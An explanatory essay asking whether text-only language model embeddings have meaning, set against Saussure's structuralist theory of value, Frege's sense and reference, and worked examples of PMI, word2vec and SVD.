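# Meaning without reference: structuralism and language model embeddings

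## The question, and the distinctions it depends on

In linguistics, structuralism is the view that a word gets its meaning from its place among the other words of its language, rather than from standing for a thing. The classic source is the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who taught this view in Geneva in the years before the First World War. Saussure held that a sign joins a form (the signifier) to a concept (the signified), and he called what a sign contributes through its relations to other signs its "value". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to test the idea. They turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated from how words occur with other words, without using the things the words refer to.

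In a language model trained only on text, the numbers for "cat" are close to those for "dog" and far from those for "mortgage", though nobody arranged them that way by hand. *Chapter 3 · Embeddings*, an online tutorial, makes the same point about "tiger" and "lion", which end up close together as a by-product of training a model to predict text. But the model has had no camera or microphone, and no contact with cats or dogs. The question is whether "cat" means anything in such a model.

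A structuralist has a reason to answer yes, since structuralism holds that meaning consists in relations between words, such as being near "dog" and far from "mortgage". Someone who thinks "cat" has its meaning because it stands for cats has a reason to answer no, since nothing in the training ties the numbers to an animal. The puzzle is clearest for a model trained only on text, because many current models also train on images and sound. Before taking a side, it helps to know which sense of "mean" each side is using, since the word has at least two.

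### Reference and sense

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it is about, which is called the word's referent. Proper names are the simplest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) starts from the true sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States". Replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes the sentence false. The only relevant change is which man the name stands for, so the name plausibly contributes that man to the truth of the sentence. A phrase like "is a cat" is usually paired with a function that takes an object as input and returns "true" if the object is a cat and "false" if it isn't. In both cases, reference connects language to the world and allows a sentence to be right or wrong about something.

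The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1892 that two expressions with the same referent can differ in meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus. But "the evening star is the morning star" is informative, and someone could doubt it, while nobody learns anything from "the evening star is the evening star". Frege concluded that an expression has a sense as well as a reference. The sense is the way the expression presents its referent, which he called the "mode of presentation". The two names differ in sense because they present Venus in different ways.

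An example from the philosopher W. V. Quine shows that this is more than a matter of what people find interesting. Let "cordate" mean an animal with a heart and "renate" an animal with kidneys, and suppose that every animal with one has the other. The two words then have the same reference, but "John believes that all cordates are cordates" can be true while "John believes that all cordates are renates" is false, because John may never have thought about kidneys. Philosophers introduced reference to explain what a word contributes to the truth of the sentences it occurs in, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't fully explain that here.

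People also understand some expressions that have no referent. "Odysseus" may be one. Frege gave the example of "the least rapidly convergent series". For every convergent series of numbers, there is another that converges more slowly, so the phrase provably refers to nothing.

For Frege, sense is public. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, retells Frege's comparison with a person looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is like the referent. The image in the telescope's lens is like the sense, because it depends on where the telescope stands but anyone who steps up to the eyepiece can see it. The image on the observer's retina is like the "conception", or inner picture, which differs from person to person.

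Frege described sense as a way of presenting a referent and never defined it as a position among other words, so his account is not in itself structuralist. He also left sense vague enough that his readers still disagree about it. Some, such as the philosopher Gareth Evans, hold that a sense without a referent is impossible, although Frege himself allowed it in ordinary language. Schüle follows Frege on this point and argues that the embeddings of a text-only model have much in common with senses: they can be shared, they sit somewhere between the written sign and the object, and they can exist without a referent. For now, it matters only that "does it have meaning?" and "does it have reference?" may have different answers.

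### What a language model does with a word

A language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "so long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, such as 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and predicts again from the longer text. Developers train the model on a very large body of text by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the textbook's examples, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

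Those pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words usually stay whole, while a rarer one such as "Leiden" may split into "Lei" and "den". Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. In the model that *Chapter 3 · Embeddings* uses, the token for "cat" is number 9059. This number doesn't encode anything about cats, and token 9060 need not have anything to do with them either. Its only use is to pick out a row in a table, which for this model has 248,320 rows, one for each token, and 1,024 columns. Row 9059 is a list, or vector, of 1,024 numbers called the embedding of "cat".

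A token number only tells words apart. *Language Modeling, Transformers*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, shows the limitation of such a code with an example in which "cat" is 1 0 0, "dog" is 0 1 0 and "bird" is 0 0 1. Every word is equally far from every other, so the code holds no information about which words are alike. An embedding represents each word with many numbers that can take any value, which allows some words to be closer together than others.

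The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Picture each vector as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the formula:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose "cat" is (3, 4), "dog" is (4, 3) and "mortgage" is (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, so the bottom line is 25 for every pair. For "cat" and "dog", the top line is 12 + 12 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For "cat" and "mortgage", the top line is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. With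 the slides' code, every pair of different words has a similarity of 0.

Rotating all three arrows by the same angle changes each word's numbers but leaves every similarity the same. So we can't tell from the numbers for "cat" alone which words are near it. Schüle says of models in general that a single vector is "just a bunch of numbers" and represents something only in relation to the other vectors in the same space. This dependence on relations makes people think of Saussure.

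The row in the table is only a token's starting vector. As the model processes a sentence, it recomputes each token's vector using the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets one vector beside "money" and another beside "river". The fixed vector is called a static embedding, and the recomputed one a contextual embedding. The puzzle about "cat" arises for both.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

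People who say that language models show meaning to be a matter of relations between words may have any of three claims in mind:

- The sufficiency thesis: relations among signs are all there is to meaning. Once the place of "cat" among the other words is settled, nothing about its meaning is left over.
- The component thesis: relations among signs fix one part of meaning, and something else fixes reference. The something else might be perception, or action, or the history of how people have used the word.
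- The recovery thesis: a learner can recover much of what words mean from how they occur with other words.

The sufficiency thesis and the component thesis can't both be true if reference is part of meaning. A defender of sufficiency must therefore argue either that reference, however important, is not part of what a word means, or that relations among signs are enough to fix reference as well. An objection that defeats one of these positions may not affect the other.

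The recovery thesis is about what a person or program could find out from text, while the sufficiency and component theses are about what meaning consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what an expression means from the question of which facts give it that meaning, and compares the philosopher to an anthropologist studying table manners. The anthropologist can describe a community's rules, or can ask what about the community puts those rules in force. How an outsider could find out the rules is a further question. An anthropologist might learn most of them from old etiquette books without ever attending a meal, but it wouldn't follow that the books make the rules binding.

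That is why a person can accept recovery and reject sufficiency. Jurafsky and Martin describe a reader who doesn't know the word "difficult" and comes across "It was difficult to make it up the steep hill" and "What a difficult decision!" The reader has already seen "hard" used about steep hills and decisions, and so may work out that "difficult" means something similar. Now suppose a philosopher believes that "difficult" means what it does because it stands for a feature of tasks, namely that they take effort. She can accept all of this and say that writers use both words about steep hills because climbing them takes effort. On her view, the pattern in the text is an effect of what the words stand for, so it is good evidence of their meaning but isn't the meaning itself. A structuralist can reply that the meaning of "difficult" consists in relations of this kind. Both expect the reader to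 succeed, so the reader's success doesn't decide between them. Nor does the nearness of "cat" and "dog" in a model, for the same reason.

The reader in this example, however, already knows the word "hard", presumably after some experience of hills, and learns that a new word resembles it. A text-only model starts with no words, and how much meaning it can recover is a separate and harder question. Jurafsky and Martin claim only that "some aspects of meaning" can be learned from text alone, and add that contact with the world, or vision, can make models more powerful.

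The sufficiency thesis doesn't imply recovery either. Relations among signs might be all there is to meaning even if which words occur near each other is a poor guide to those relations, or no actual body of text is large enough to show them. Many people will want to combine recovery with the component thesis. Schüle comes close to this, arguing that embeddings can carry something like sense, while text-only models lack reference, or at least direct reference.

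### Meaning, understanding and consciousness

None of the three theses is about whether a language model is conscious. Words on a printed page have meaning although the page has no inner life, and an animal may well have an inner life without having words. Schüle distinguishes what constitutes a word's meaning from what it takes to grasp it, and notes that the theories of Frege and his successor Bertrand Russell do not directly involve intentions, beliefs or consciousness. Whether or not someone believes that models have experiences, they can consistently hold or deny that a model's "cat" has a meaning. van Duijn and colleagues describe the behavioural evidence on whether models understand language as extensive, but the behavioural evidence on whether they are conscious as sparse. The evidence on consciousness consists largely of what models say about themselves, which researchers generally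 regard as weak evidence.

To understand a word is at least to grasp what it means, so a view about meaning places some limits on a view about understanding. But people also use "understand" to mean being able to apply a word reliably, reason with it, or explain it to someone else, and a system might do one of these but not another. Van Duijn and colleagues report a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the dispute a year later and suggested that the question may have no single answer because there is more than one kind of understanding.

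## Saussure's theory of linguistic value

After Saussure died in 1913, his Geneva colleagues Charles Bally and Albert Sechehaye compiled the book that made him famous from students' notes on three series of his lectures. It was published in 1916, and Wade Baskin translated it into English as Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1959). In their preface, they admit that they had missed the last lectures, that Saussure had destroyed his drafts, and that he probably would not have authorised the book, so it is risky to rely heavily on any single phrase. But the central idea is his own. Bronckart (2018) quotes a manuscript passage in which Saussure wrote that there are really only differences between forms and differences between meanings.

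### The sign, and how it divides thought and sound

Saussure opens the chapter on the sign in the *Course in General Linguistics* by rejecting the view that a language is a list of names for things, in which Latin would have *arbor* for trees, *equos* for horses, and so on. He objects that this view assumes ideas exist ready-made before words, leaves open whether a name is a sound or something in the mind, and makes the link between a name and a thing look simple.

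Saussure replaces the name and the thing with the signifier and the signified. He also calls the signifier a "sound-image" because it is the mental impression of a sound, not the sound itself. This is why people can recite a poem to themselves without moving their lips. The signified is a concept, so it is also in the mind, and an actual tree is not part of the sign *arbor*.

The bond between signifier and signified is arbitrary. Nothing about the idea of a sister requires the sounds of French *sœur*, and the signified "ox" has the signifier *bœuf* in French and *Ochs* in German. By "arbitrary" Saussure means that the bond has no natural basis, not that speakers can choose their words. A community inherits its words and can't change them at will, a situation he compares to a stacked deck. He answers the objection that some words imitate sounds by noting that such words are few, differ between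 languages (English dogs go "bow-wow", French ones *ouaoua*), and change over time like other words. "Pigeon", for example, comes from Latin *pipio*, which originally imitated a bird's call.

Saussure argues that neither concepts nor sounds are divided into units before language. This means a language cannot be a list of names for existing concepts, which the account so far would still allow. He describes thought without language as "a shapeless and indistinct mass" and considers sound just as vague. A language divides both at once by joining stretches of sound to stretches of thought. Saussure compares this to a sheet of paper, with thought on the front and sound on the back, where cutting one side also cuts the other. *Lost and not found* (Gasparov, 2017) treats this two-sidedness as one of Saussure's two basic principles, alongside arbitrariness. On this principle, the form and meaning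 of a sign exist only in relation to each other.

Saussure's claim that there are no distinct ideas before language is the boldest in the chapter, and he gives little support for it. He says that philosophers and linguists have always agreed that people could not clearly tell two ideas apart without signs. Even if they had all agreed, people might need signs to tell ideas apart clearly and still have some distinct ideas before language. Most of what follows needs only the weaker claim that different languages can draw the boundaries between ideas in different places.

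### Sheep, coins and chess pieces

Saussure's best-known example compares English "sheep" with French *mouton*. The two words may share a signification, but they differ in value. English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat on the table, which limits what "sheep" covers, while French uses *mouton* for both the animal and the meat. Words within one language also limit one another. If French *redouter* ("dread") disappeared, its content would pass to competitors such as *craindre* ("fear") and *avoir peur* ("be afraid").

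On the sheet of paper, signification is the relation between the front and back of one piece, and value depends on how that piece fits with the pieces around it. To show that a word needs both, Saussure turns to money. To know what a five-franc coin is worth, you have to know two things:

- You can exchange it for a fixed amount of something unlike it, such as bread.
- You can compare it with things like it, such as a one-franc coin or a dollar.

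In the same way, a speaker can "exchange" a word for an idea and compare it with other words.

Comparison with other coins is not enough to determine a coin's value. If every price doubled overnight, a five-franc coin would still be worth five one-franc coins, but it would buy half as much bread. A person who knew only how the coins relate to each other could not detect the change. If words were like that, Saussure's own example would count against the sufficiency thesis, since a word's value would depend on something outside the system of words as well as on its place in the system.

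But the idea for which a speaker exchanges a word is not much like bread, which exists whether or not anyone mints coins. The idea is the other half of the sign, and Saussure later says that the concept is initially "nothing", only a value determined by its relations with similar values. Without those relations, he says, there would be no signification either. So he lists two requirements and then explains one largely through the other. The bread comparison gives some support to the component thesis, and the later remark gives some to the sufficiency thesis.

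Chess suits the sufficiency thesis better. A knight's role in the game doesn't depend on its wood or its horse's head. If it gets lost, the players can replace it with any object, even one that looks nothing like a knight, as long as they give it the same value. A knight in play doesn't stand for anything, so chess has no equivalent of bread. This also weakens the comparison with language, since people do use the word "sheep" to talk about sheep.

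Signifiers work the same way as signifieds. Many French speakers roll their *r* with the tip of the tongue and others make the sound further back, but this makes no difference to the language. Saussure remarks that he could even pronounce it like the *ch* in German *Bach*. A German speaker could not do this, because German distinguishes the two sounds. Likewise, a person may write the letter *t* in several ways as long as nobody confuses it with *l* or *d*. In Czech, the genitive plural of *žena* ("woman") is *žen*, with no ending, and this form marks the genitive plural only because it differs from the other forms of the word.

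From such cases Saussure draws his most famous conclusion, that in language there are "only differences without positive terms". People often quote this line without the next paragraph, where he limits it to the signified and the signifier taken separately. Their combination, he says, is "a positive fact", and the only kind of fact that a language has. He therefore calls the ideas of father and mother "different", and likewise the sound-images of the two words, but he calls the two whole signs "distinct" and the relation between them "opposition". A language, then, contains differences among signifiers and among signifieds, but also pairings of the two, such as the pairing of the sounds of *juger* with the concept "to judge".

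### Words in sequence and words in memory

Saussure holds that a word's value comes from its relations to other words, and he describes two kinds of relation. A syntagmatic relation holds between units that occur together in a sequence, such as the words of "God is good" or the two parts of "re-read". An associative relation holds between a unit and others that speakers connect with it in memory but that are absent from the sentence. He compares a word to a column in a building. The column has a syntagmatic relation to the beam it supports. If it is Doric, it also brings to mind the Ionic and Corinthian columns that the architect might have used, and its relation to them is associative.

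Saussure's example of an associative group is French *enseignement* ("teaching"). It calls to mind *enseigner* ("teach") through the shared stem, *armement* through the shared ending, *éducation* through the similar meaning and *justement* ("precisely") through sound alone. Later linguists mostly speak of paradigmatic relations, a term that usually covers only words that can replace one another in the same position. Saussure's notion is wider, since it includes *enseigner*, a verb that can rarely replace *enseignement*.

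Speaking uses both kinds of relation at once. A French speaker who says *marchons!* ("let's walk!") chooses it over *marche!* and *marchez!*, which address the command to other people, and over *montons!* ("let's go up!"), which names another action. If *marche!* and *marchez!* did not exist, the value of *marchons!* would change. Similarly, if all the other words containing *dé-* or *faire* vanished from French, no one could divide *défaire* ("undo") into those parts, and it would become a single unit. So Saussure's relations have a good deal of internal order, and he says that everything in language comes down to differences "but also to groupings".

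The Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev took further Saussure's claim that language is "a form and not a substance". In his *Prolegomena to a Theory of Language* (1943), he set out to describe languages on that basis. He distinguished an expression plane, roughly Saussure's signifiers, from a content plane, roughly the signifieds, and on each plane he separated form from substance. The form of the content is the way a language draws distinctions in meaning. Danish *træ*, for example, covers both a tree and its wood, where German has *Baum* and *Holz*, and Welsh *glas* covers blue and some of what English speakers call green or grey. Hjelmslev dropped Saussure's account of thought as a shapeless mass until language divides it, because a theory of form can be stated without settling what came first.

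Hjelmslev used a substitution test to find the elements of a language. Changing the *p* of "pit" to *b* gives "bit", which has a different content, so *p* and *b* are separate elements in English. Replacing one pronunciation of the French *r* with another doesn't change the content, so the two count as one element. The test also works from content to expression. By comparing words such as "ram", "ewe", "stallion" and "mare", Hjelmslev split the content of "ram" into "he" and "sheep", much as one splits a word into sounds. To apply the test, a linguist has to learn from speakers whether two contents are the same or different, but not what either content is about. An element is then just an intersection of relations, and a complete description would not mention sounds or the things words refer to.

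### Why difference alone is not enough

How much the relations between signs could determine on their own depends on which relations they are. Saussure says at one point that the most precise characteristic of concepts is "in being what the others are not". Taken literally, this can't distinguish any sign from any other, because it is equally true of all of them.

Suppose a language has *n* signs, and the only facts about them are that each differs from every other. Then every sign has the same property of differing from *n* − 1 others, and exchanging any two signs leaves all the facts unchanged. With four signs, the facts stay the same under all 24 ways of arranging them. These facts therefore determine only how many signs there are.

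Differences in sound between the signs don't solve the problem. Anyone who can hear the sounds can tell the signs apart, but still can't tell which concept goes with which sound, because the concepts are as interchangeable as before. A strict version of Saussure's theory also could not appeal to what the signifiers actually sound like, because it holds that they too consist only of differences.

Relations richer than mere difference can distinguish words. Suppose a language has four words, "the", "cat", "dog" and "sleeps", and permits two sentences, "the cat sleeps" and "the dog sleeps". Word order identifies "the", the only word that comes first, and "sleeps", the only one that comes last, but "cat" and "dog" are still interchangeable. If we add "barks" and permit "the dog barks" but not "the cat barks", we can distinguish "cat" and "dog" too. These relations don't specify what a dog is,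 and whether a much richer structure could is a question for later. But the example is enough to show that Saussure needs his syntagmatic and associative relations, not just difference in general. His own examples rely on specific relations. *Redouter* is limited by its neighbour *craindre* but not by the word for "chair", and the rules of chess define a knight by how it moves, not just as a piece that isn't a bishop.

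Buddhist philosophers in India had argued about a similar theory more than a thousand years earlier. Dignaga, who lived around 500 CE, held that a word applies to things by excluding others, which is called *apoha* in Sanskrit. Rival schools explained the word "cow" by a universal, a real "cowness" present in every cow. Dignaga rejected universals, so he said that "cow" means something like "not a non-cow". For Dignaga, words exclude other things in the world, whereas Saussure's differences hold between concepts and between sound-images. But both tried to explain meaning without giving each word a positive item of its own.

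Kumarila, a Mimamsa philosopher of about the seventh century, objected that explaining meaning by exclusion is circular. To understand "cow" by exclusion, a learner has to know which things are non-cows. But a non-cow is just anything that isn't a cow, so she has to know what cows are already, in which case she learns nothing from the exclusion.

Dharmakirti, Dignaga's most influential successor, started his reply from individual animals. He held that they share no universal but have similar effects on people, who respond to them with the same judgement and can use them for the same purposes. He compared them to different herbs that all bring down a fever without having a common ingredient. People group things by such effects, and the word then excludes whatever falls outside the group. He also argued that the same objection applies to those who believe in universals, since a teacher who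 points at a tree must still get the pupil to separate trees from everything else. The reply is a good one, but it relies on what things do and how people respond to them, so exclusion is only part of the account.

A structuralist could answer Kumarila without appealing to anything outside the language. The mutual dependence of "cow" and its neighbours need not be a problem, provided the relations between them carry enough information. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 together determine that *x* is 6 and *y* is 4, though neither equation gives either number alone. We could infer almost nothing about either number from *x* ≠ *y* alone. "Cow" and "non-cow" fail the condition because the only relation between them is that each is what the other isn't.

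### What differences between languages show

Saussure has another argument against ready-made ideas. If words stood for concepts that existed beforehand, he says, every word would have an exact equivalent in every other language, but not every word does. French *louer* covers both letting a house and renting one, for which German has separate verbs, *vermieten* and *mieten*. Sanskrit has a special form for two of something, the dual, so its plural normally starts at three, while the French plural starts at two. He adds that in some languages it is impossible to say "sit in the sun".

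The observations are sound, but the conclusion goes too far. The examples refute the idea of a single stock of concepts that every language labels in the same way. They don't rule out that many concepts could be available before language, with each language naming a different selection. Similarly, two countries may divide the same stretch of land into different postal districts, but the land was still there beforehand and the districts are still areas of it.

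Saussure's examples give even less reason to doubt that words refer. Someone who thinks they do can say that "sheep" applies to the animals, "mutton" to the meat and *mouton* to both. That is a difference in reference, and it is hard to explain the example without mentioning it. The same goes for *louer* and the Sanskrit plural. In each case the languages group things differently, and describing how means talking about the things. A boundary between things can still depend on other words, so structuralists are entitled to say that the neighbouring word helps to explain why the boundary falls where it does. For example, one reason English speakers don't normally call the meat "sheep" is that they have "mutton".

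In a 1939 article, reprinted in *Problèmes de linguistique générale* (1966), the French linguist Émile Benveniste argued that Saussure had relied on things in the world, without saying so, in an earlier step of his theory. Saussure defines the sign as a concept joined to a sound-image and leaves out the thing itself. He then argues that the bond is arbitrary because the French say *bœuf* and the Germans say *Ochs*. But these words are alternatives only if they are words for the same thing, and what they have in common is the animal. Saussure thus brings back "by a detour" the third term that his definition had excluded. For Benveniste, the link between a given sign and a given piece of reality is arbitrary, but the bond between concept and sound-image is necessary, because a French speaker learned the two together and each always calls up the other.

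Benveniste is right that Saussure's comparison of *bœuf* and *Ochs* relies on the animal itself. Saussure's own theory of value makes it difficult for him to say instead that the two words share a signified, "ox". If a signified depends on its neighbours, which differ between French and German, then the two words probably have different signifieds. *Bœuf*, for example, also means "beef", just as *mouton* also means "mutton".

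The conclusion that Benveniste attacks survives, because it can be reached from inside one language. If French speakers all exchanged their sound-images overnight, so that *bœuf* now went with the concept that *sœur* had before, and so on through the vocabulary, the concepts would keep all their relations to one another, as a chess set does when someone replaces the pieces with buttons. So nothing in a concept requires its particular sounds, which is all Saussure meant by "arbitrary". Benveniste's necessity is a habit in the speaker's mind, which Saussure had already allowed for with his image of the stacked deck. According to Krásová's Czech article *První debata o arbitrárnosti jazykového znaku*, linguists went on arguing about Benveniste's article for ten years, mostly in the Copenhagen journal *Acta Linguistica*.

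### Whether Saussure denies reference

The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny criticise structuralism in *Language and Reality* (1987) for rejecting reference. Devitt repeats the criticism in *Reference* (1998), his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He writes that structuralists apparently assume, mistakenly, that the only possible theory of reference is that words resemble what they refer to. Since words are arbitrary, that theory is false, so reference seems "God-given" to structuralists and they reject it. Devitt and Sterelny favour a causal theory, on which a name refers to a person because its use goes back to that person through a chain of speakers. This theory allows names to be arbitrary because it doesn't depend on resemblance.

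Rapaport, who reviewed the book in 1988, partly sided with the structuralists. He pointed out that internal relations, holism and the autonomy of language, all features of Saussure's theory, were central to computer programs for understanding language. This is a reason to take the theory seriously, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a program might use relations between words successfully even if reference depended on something else.

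Devitt's argument works against anyone who infers from the arbitrariness of signs that words don't refer. Saussure doesn't make that inference in the chapters on the sign and on value. None of his three complaints about the list of names is that words fail to resemble things. He infers from arbitrariness that values are relative, and even that inference is weaker than he suggests. Any sounds would have done for "cat", but it doesn't follow that the boundaries of the concept depend only on other words and not on cats.

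Wang (2025) points out in *« Référence » et « référent », un essai de mise au point* that neither "reference" nor "referent" occurs in the French text of the *Course*. Saussure defines the sign without regard to any relation it may have to the world. Wang thinks this leaves linguists free to take up that relation later, when they turn from the language as a system to speech, where people use signs to talk about something. John E. Joseph (2022) comes to a similar view from Saussure's division between the internal and external aspects of signs. The internal side involves only the system, while real-world referents belong on the external side, together with the physical production of sounds. Placing referents there need not mean denying that they exist, since nobody takes Saussure to have denied that speakers produce sounds.

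The state of the book also suggests that Saussure set reference aside rather than denying it. He promised his students a "linguistics of speaking" but never gave it, and Bally and Sechehaye warn in the preface that the lectures hardly touch on semantics. He does say that the content of a signified "is really fixed only by the concurrence of everything that exists outside it", meaning the other words of the language. But a signified is a concept, and a theory of what gives concepts their content may leave open what the concepts are about. He also writes that a word's value can change "without either its meaning or its sound being affected", because a neighbouring word has changed. If he meant this literally, he did not think value was the whole of meaning, and anyone who holds the sufficiency thesis has to argue for it on other grounds.

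## How embeddings are computed from the contexts of words

Saussure held that a word's value comes from its relations to other words, but he gave no way to measure those relations. The American linguist Zellig Harris found a way to do so by comparing the contexts where words occur. In "Distributional Structure" (1954), he defined the distribution of a word as the sum of all its environments, meaning the words around it each time it occurs. He argued that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings, a claim now known as the distributional hypothesis. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" fit into almost all the same sentences. "Lawyer" fits into many of them, but not those about having one's eyes examined.

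Harris wanted to describe languages without appealing to meaning. Leonard Bloomfield, who dominated American linguistics when Harris was starting out, had argued that linguists could define few meanings precisely. They can define "salt" because chemists know what salt is, but no science defines "love". A grammar based on meanings would therefore depend on guesswork, whereas anyone with a record of what speakers said can check which words occurred together. Harris thought a description in terms of distribution could be "complete without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". He accepted that words have meanings, and claimed that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution. This claim supports the recovery thesis but doesn't establish the sufficiency thesis.

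Papers on embeddings also often quote the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". One of his examples was "ass", which often appears with "silly" and "obstinate". But Firth considered this only one of several kinds of meaning. He also wanted linguists to study the "context of situation", which includes who is speaking and what they are doing, so he is a poor authority for the view that text is enough.

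### From counts to vectors

Suppose we count how often each of four nouns in a short text occurs within a few words of "fed", "furry", "drank" and "hot". We use invented counts to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | fed | furry | drank | hot | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| dog | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| tea | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| coffee | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| total | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 40 |

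Each row is already a vector, so we could compare the rows directly, but some words occur near everything and would inflate the similarities. If we added a column for "the" with a count of 50 in every row, the cosine similarity of "cat" and "tea" would rise from 0.47 to 0.99, although "the" gives no information about either word.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) solves this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a word *w* and a context word *c*, the definition is:

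PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all the counted pairs that consist of *w* and *c*, while P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each of them. For "cat" and "furry", P(w, c) is 4/40, or 0.1. "Cat" accounts for 10/40 of the pairs and "furry" for 9/40, so by chance we would expect them together in 0.25 × 0.225 = 0.056 of the pairs. The actual share is 1.78 times as large, and the logarithm of 1.78 to base 2 is 0.83. A positive PMI means that two words occur together more often than chance predicts, and a negative PMI means less often. Doing the same for every cell gives:

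| | fed | furry | drank | hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.54 | 0.83 | −1.17 | −1.46 |
| dog | 0.86 | 0.42 | −1.17 | −1.46 |
| tea | −1.46 | −1.17 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| coffee | −1.46 | −1.17 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

The extra column for "the" would now contain only zeros, and the other values would stay the same.

The cosine similarity of the "cat" and "dog" rows is 0.97, while that of "cat" and "tea" is −0.79. The "cat" and "dog" rows are similar because the two words occur with the same other words. Nothing in the table records them occurring together, and the result would be the same if no sentence in the text contained both. In the terms of the previous section, each cell records a syntagmatic relation, between words in the same stretch of text, and comparing two rows reveals a paradigmatic one, between words that could replace each other. However, the comparison doesn't show in what way the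 words are similar. "Hot" and "cold" also occur in many of the same contexts, so their vectors tend to be close despite their opposite meanings.

### How word2vec learns its vectors

Linguists and engineers built tables like this for decades. In 2013, a team at Google released word2vec, a program that learns vectors by prediction and never builds a table. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced its best-known method, skip-gram, which predicts the words around a given word. Later that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, added a shortcut called negative sampling. The combined method works as follows:

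1. The program gives each word two vectors of random numbers, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is part of another word's context.
2. It moves through the text one word at a time and pairs each word with its neighbours, for example "cat" with "furry". These are the genuine pairs.
3. For each genuine pair, it makes *k* fake ones by pairing "cat" with words drawn at random from the vocabulary, such as "treaty". Frequent words have a higher chance of being drawn.
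4. For each pair, it multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results to get a single number *x*, and converts this into a probability with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is its estimate of the chance that the pair is genuine.
5. It adjusts both vectors slightly, so that the estimate goes up if the pair was genuine and down if it was fake.

After many millions of such steps, the program keeps the first set of vectors as the embeddings and usually discards the context vectors. "Cat" and "dog" end up close together because appearing near "furry" or "fed" moves both towards the same context vectors.

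The Google team found that 5 to 20 fake pairs for each genuine one worked well for small texts, and that 2 to 5 could be enough for large ones. They also made the program skip most occurrences of very common words. Under their formula, the program skips about 99% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5% of the text, as "the" roughly does in English.

The size of the context also affects which relations the vectors capture. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) compared word2vec vectors trained using two words of context on each side with vectors trained using ten. The smaller context was much better for grammatical relations such as "decrease" and "decreases", and the larger one for facts such as which state a city is in. The distributional relations in a text therefore depend on what someone decides to count as a context.

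### What word2vec has in common with counting

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg proved that word2vec is closely related to a table of counts, though the two look very different. They did this by considering one pair of words at a time.

In the table, "cat" and "furry" occur as a genuine pair 4 times. "Cat" occurs in 10 pairs, so if *k* is 2, the program draws 20 random words for it. On average, 9/40 of these will be "furry", which makes 4.5 fake pairs. Training raises *x* for the genuine pairs and lowers it for the fake ones. The two effects balance when the estimated probability σ(x) equals the actual share of genuine pairs, which is 4 out of 8.5, or 0.47. This happens when eˣ = 4/4.5, so *x* is about −0.12.

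The same reasoning applies to every pair. If #(w, c) is the number of times *w* and *c* occur together, #(w) and #(c) are their totals, and |D| is the number of genuine pairs, the balance point is:

eˣ = #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c) · k)

Without the *k*, the right-hand side is just the ratio inside the PMI formula. Taking logarithms gives:

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

In natural logarithms, which this proof uses, the PMI of "cat" and "furry" is 0.58 and log 2 is 0.69, which gives −0.12 again. So at the optimum, multiplying a word vector by a context vector gives the PMI of the two words minus a constant. Word2vec learns by prediction, but the resulting numbers could also be calculated by counting, so the neural network's only information about words is how often they occur together.

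The proof assumes that the vectors are long enough to match every cell of the table exactly, and in practice they aren't. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia, the vocabulary had 189,533 words. The full table for that vocabulary would have about 36 billion cells, while the vectors typically have only a few hundred numbers each. Gastaldi (2021), in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?*, cites a word2vec model with 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. Word2vec therefore approximates the table, giving more weight to frequent pairs than to rare ones.

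### What compression adds

The small table shows what happens when a program has to make do with fewer numbers. A standard method called singular value decomposition finds the closest approximation to a table for any chosen number of dimensions, where "closest" means the smallest total squared error. With two dimensions, it turns the PMI table into these vectors:

| | dimension 1 | dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
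| cat | 1.99 | −0.67 |
| dog | 1.98 | −0.65 |
| tea | −1.99 | −0.67 |
| coffee | −1.98 | −0.65 |

Dimension 1 separates the animals from the drinks, although the input did not label the words by kind. Dimension 2 is nearly the same for all four words. Together, the two dimensions account for 98% of the sum of the table's squared values.

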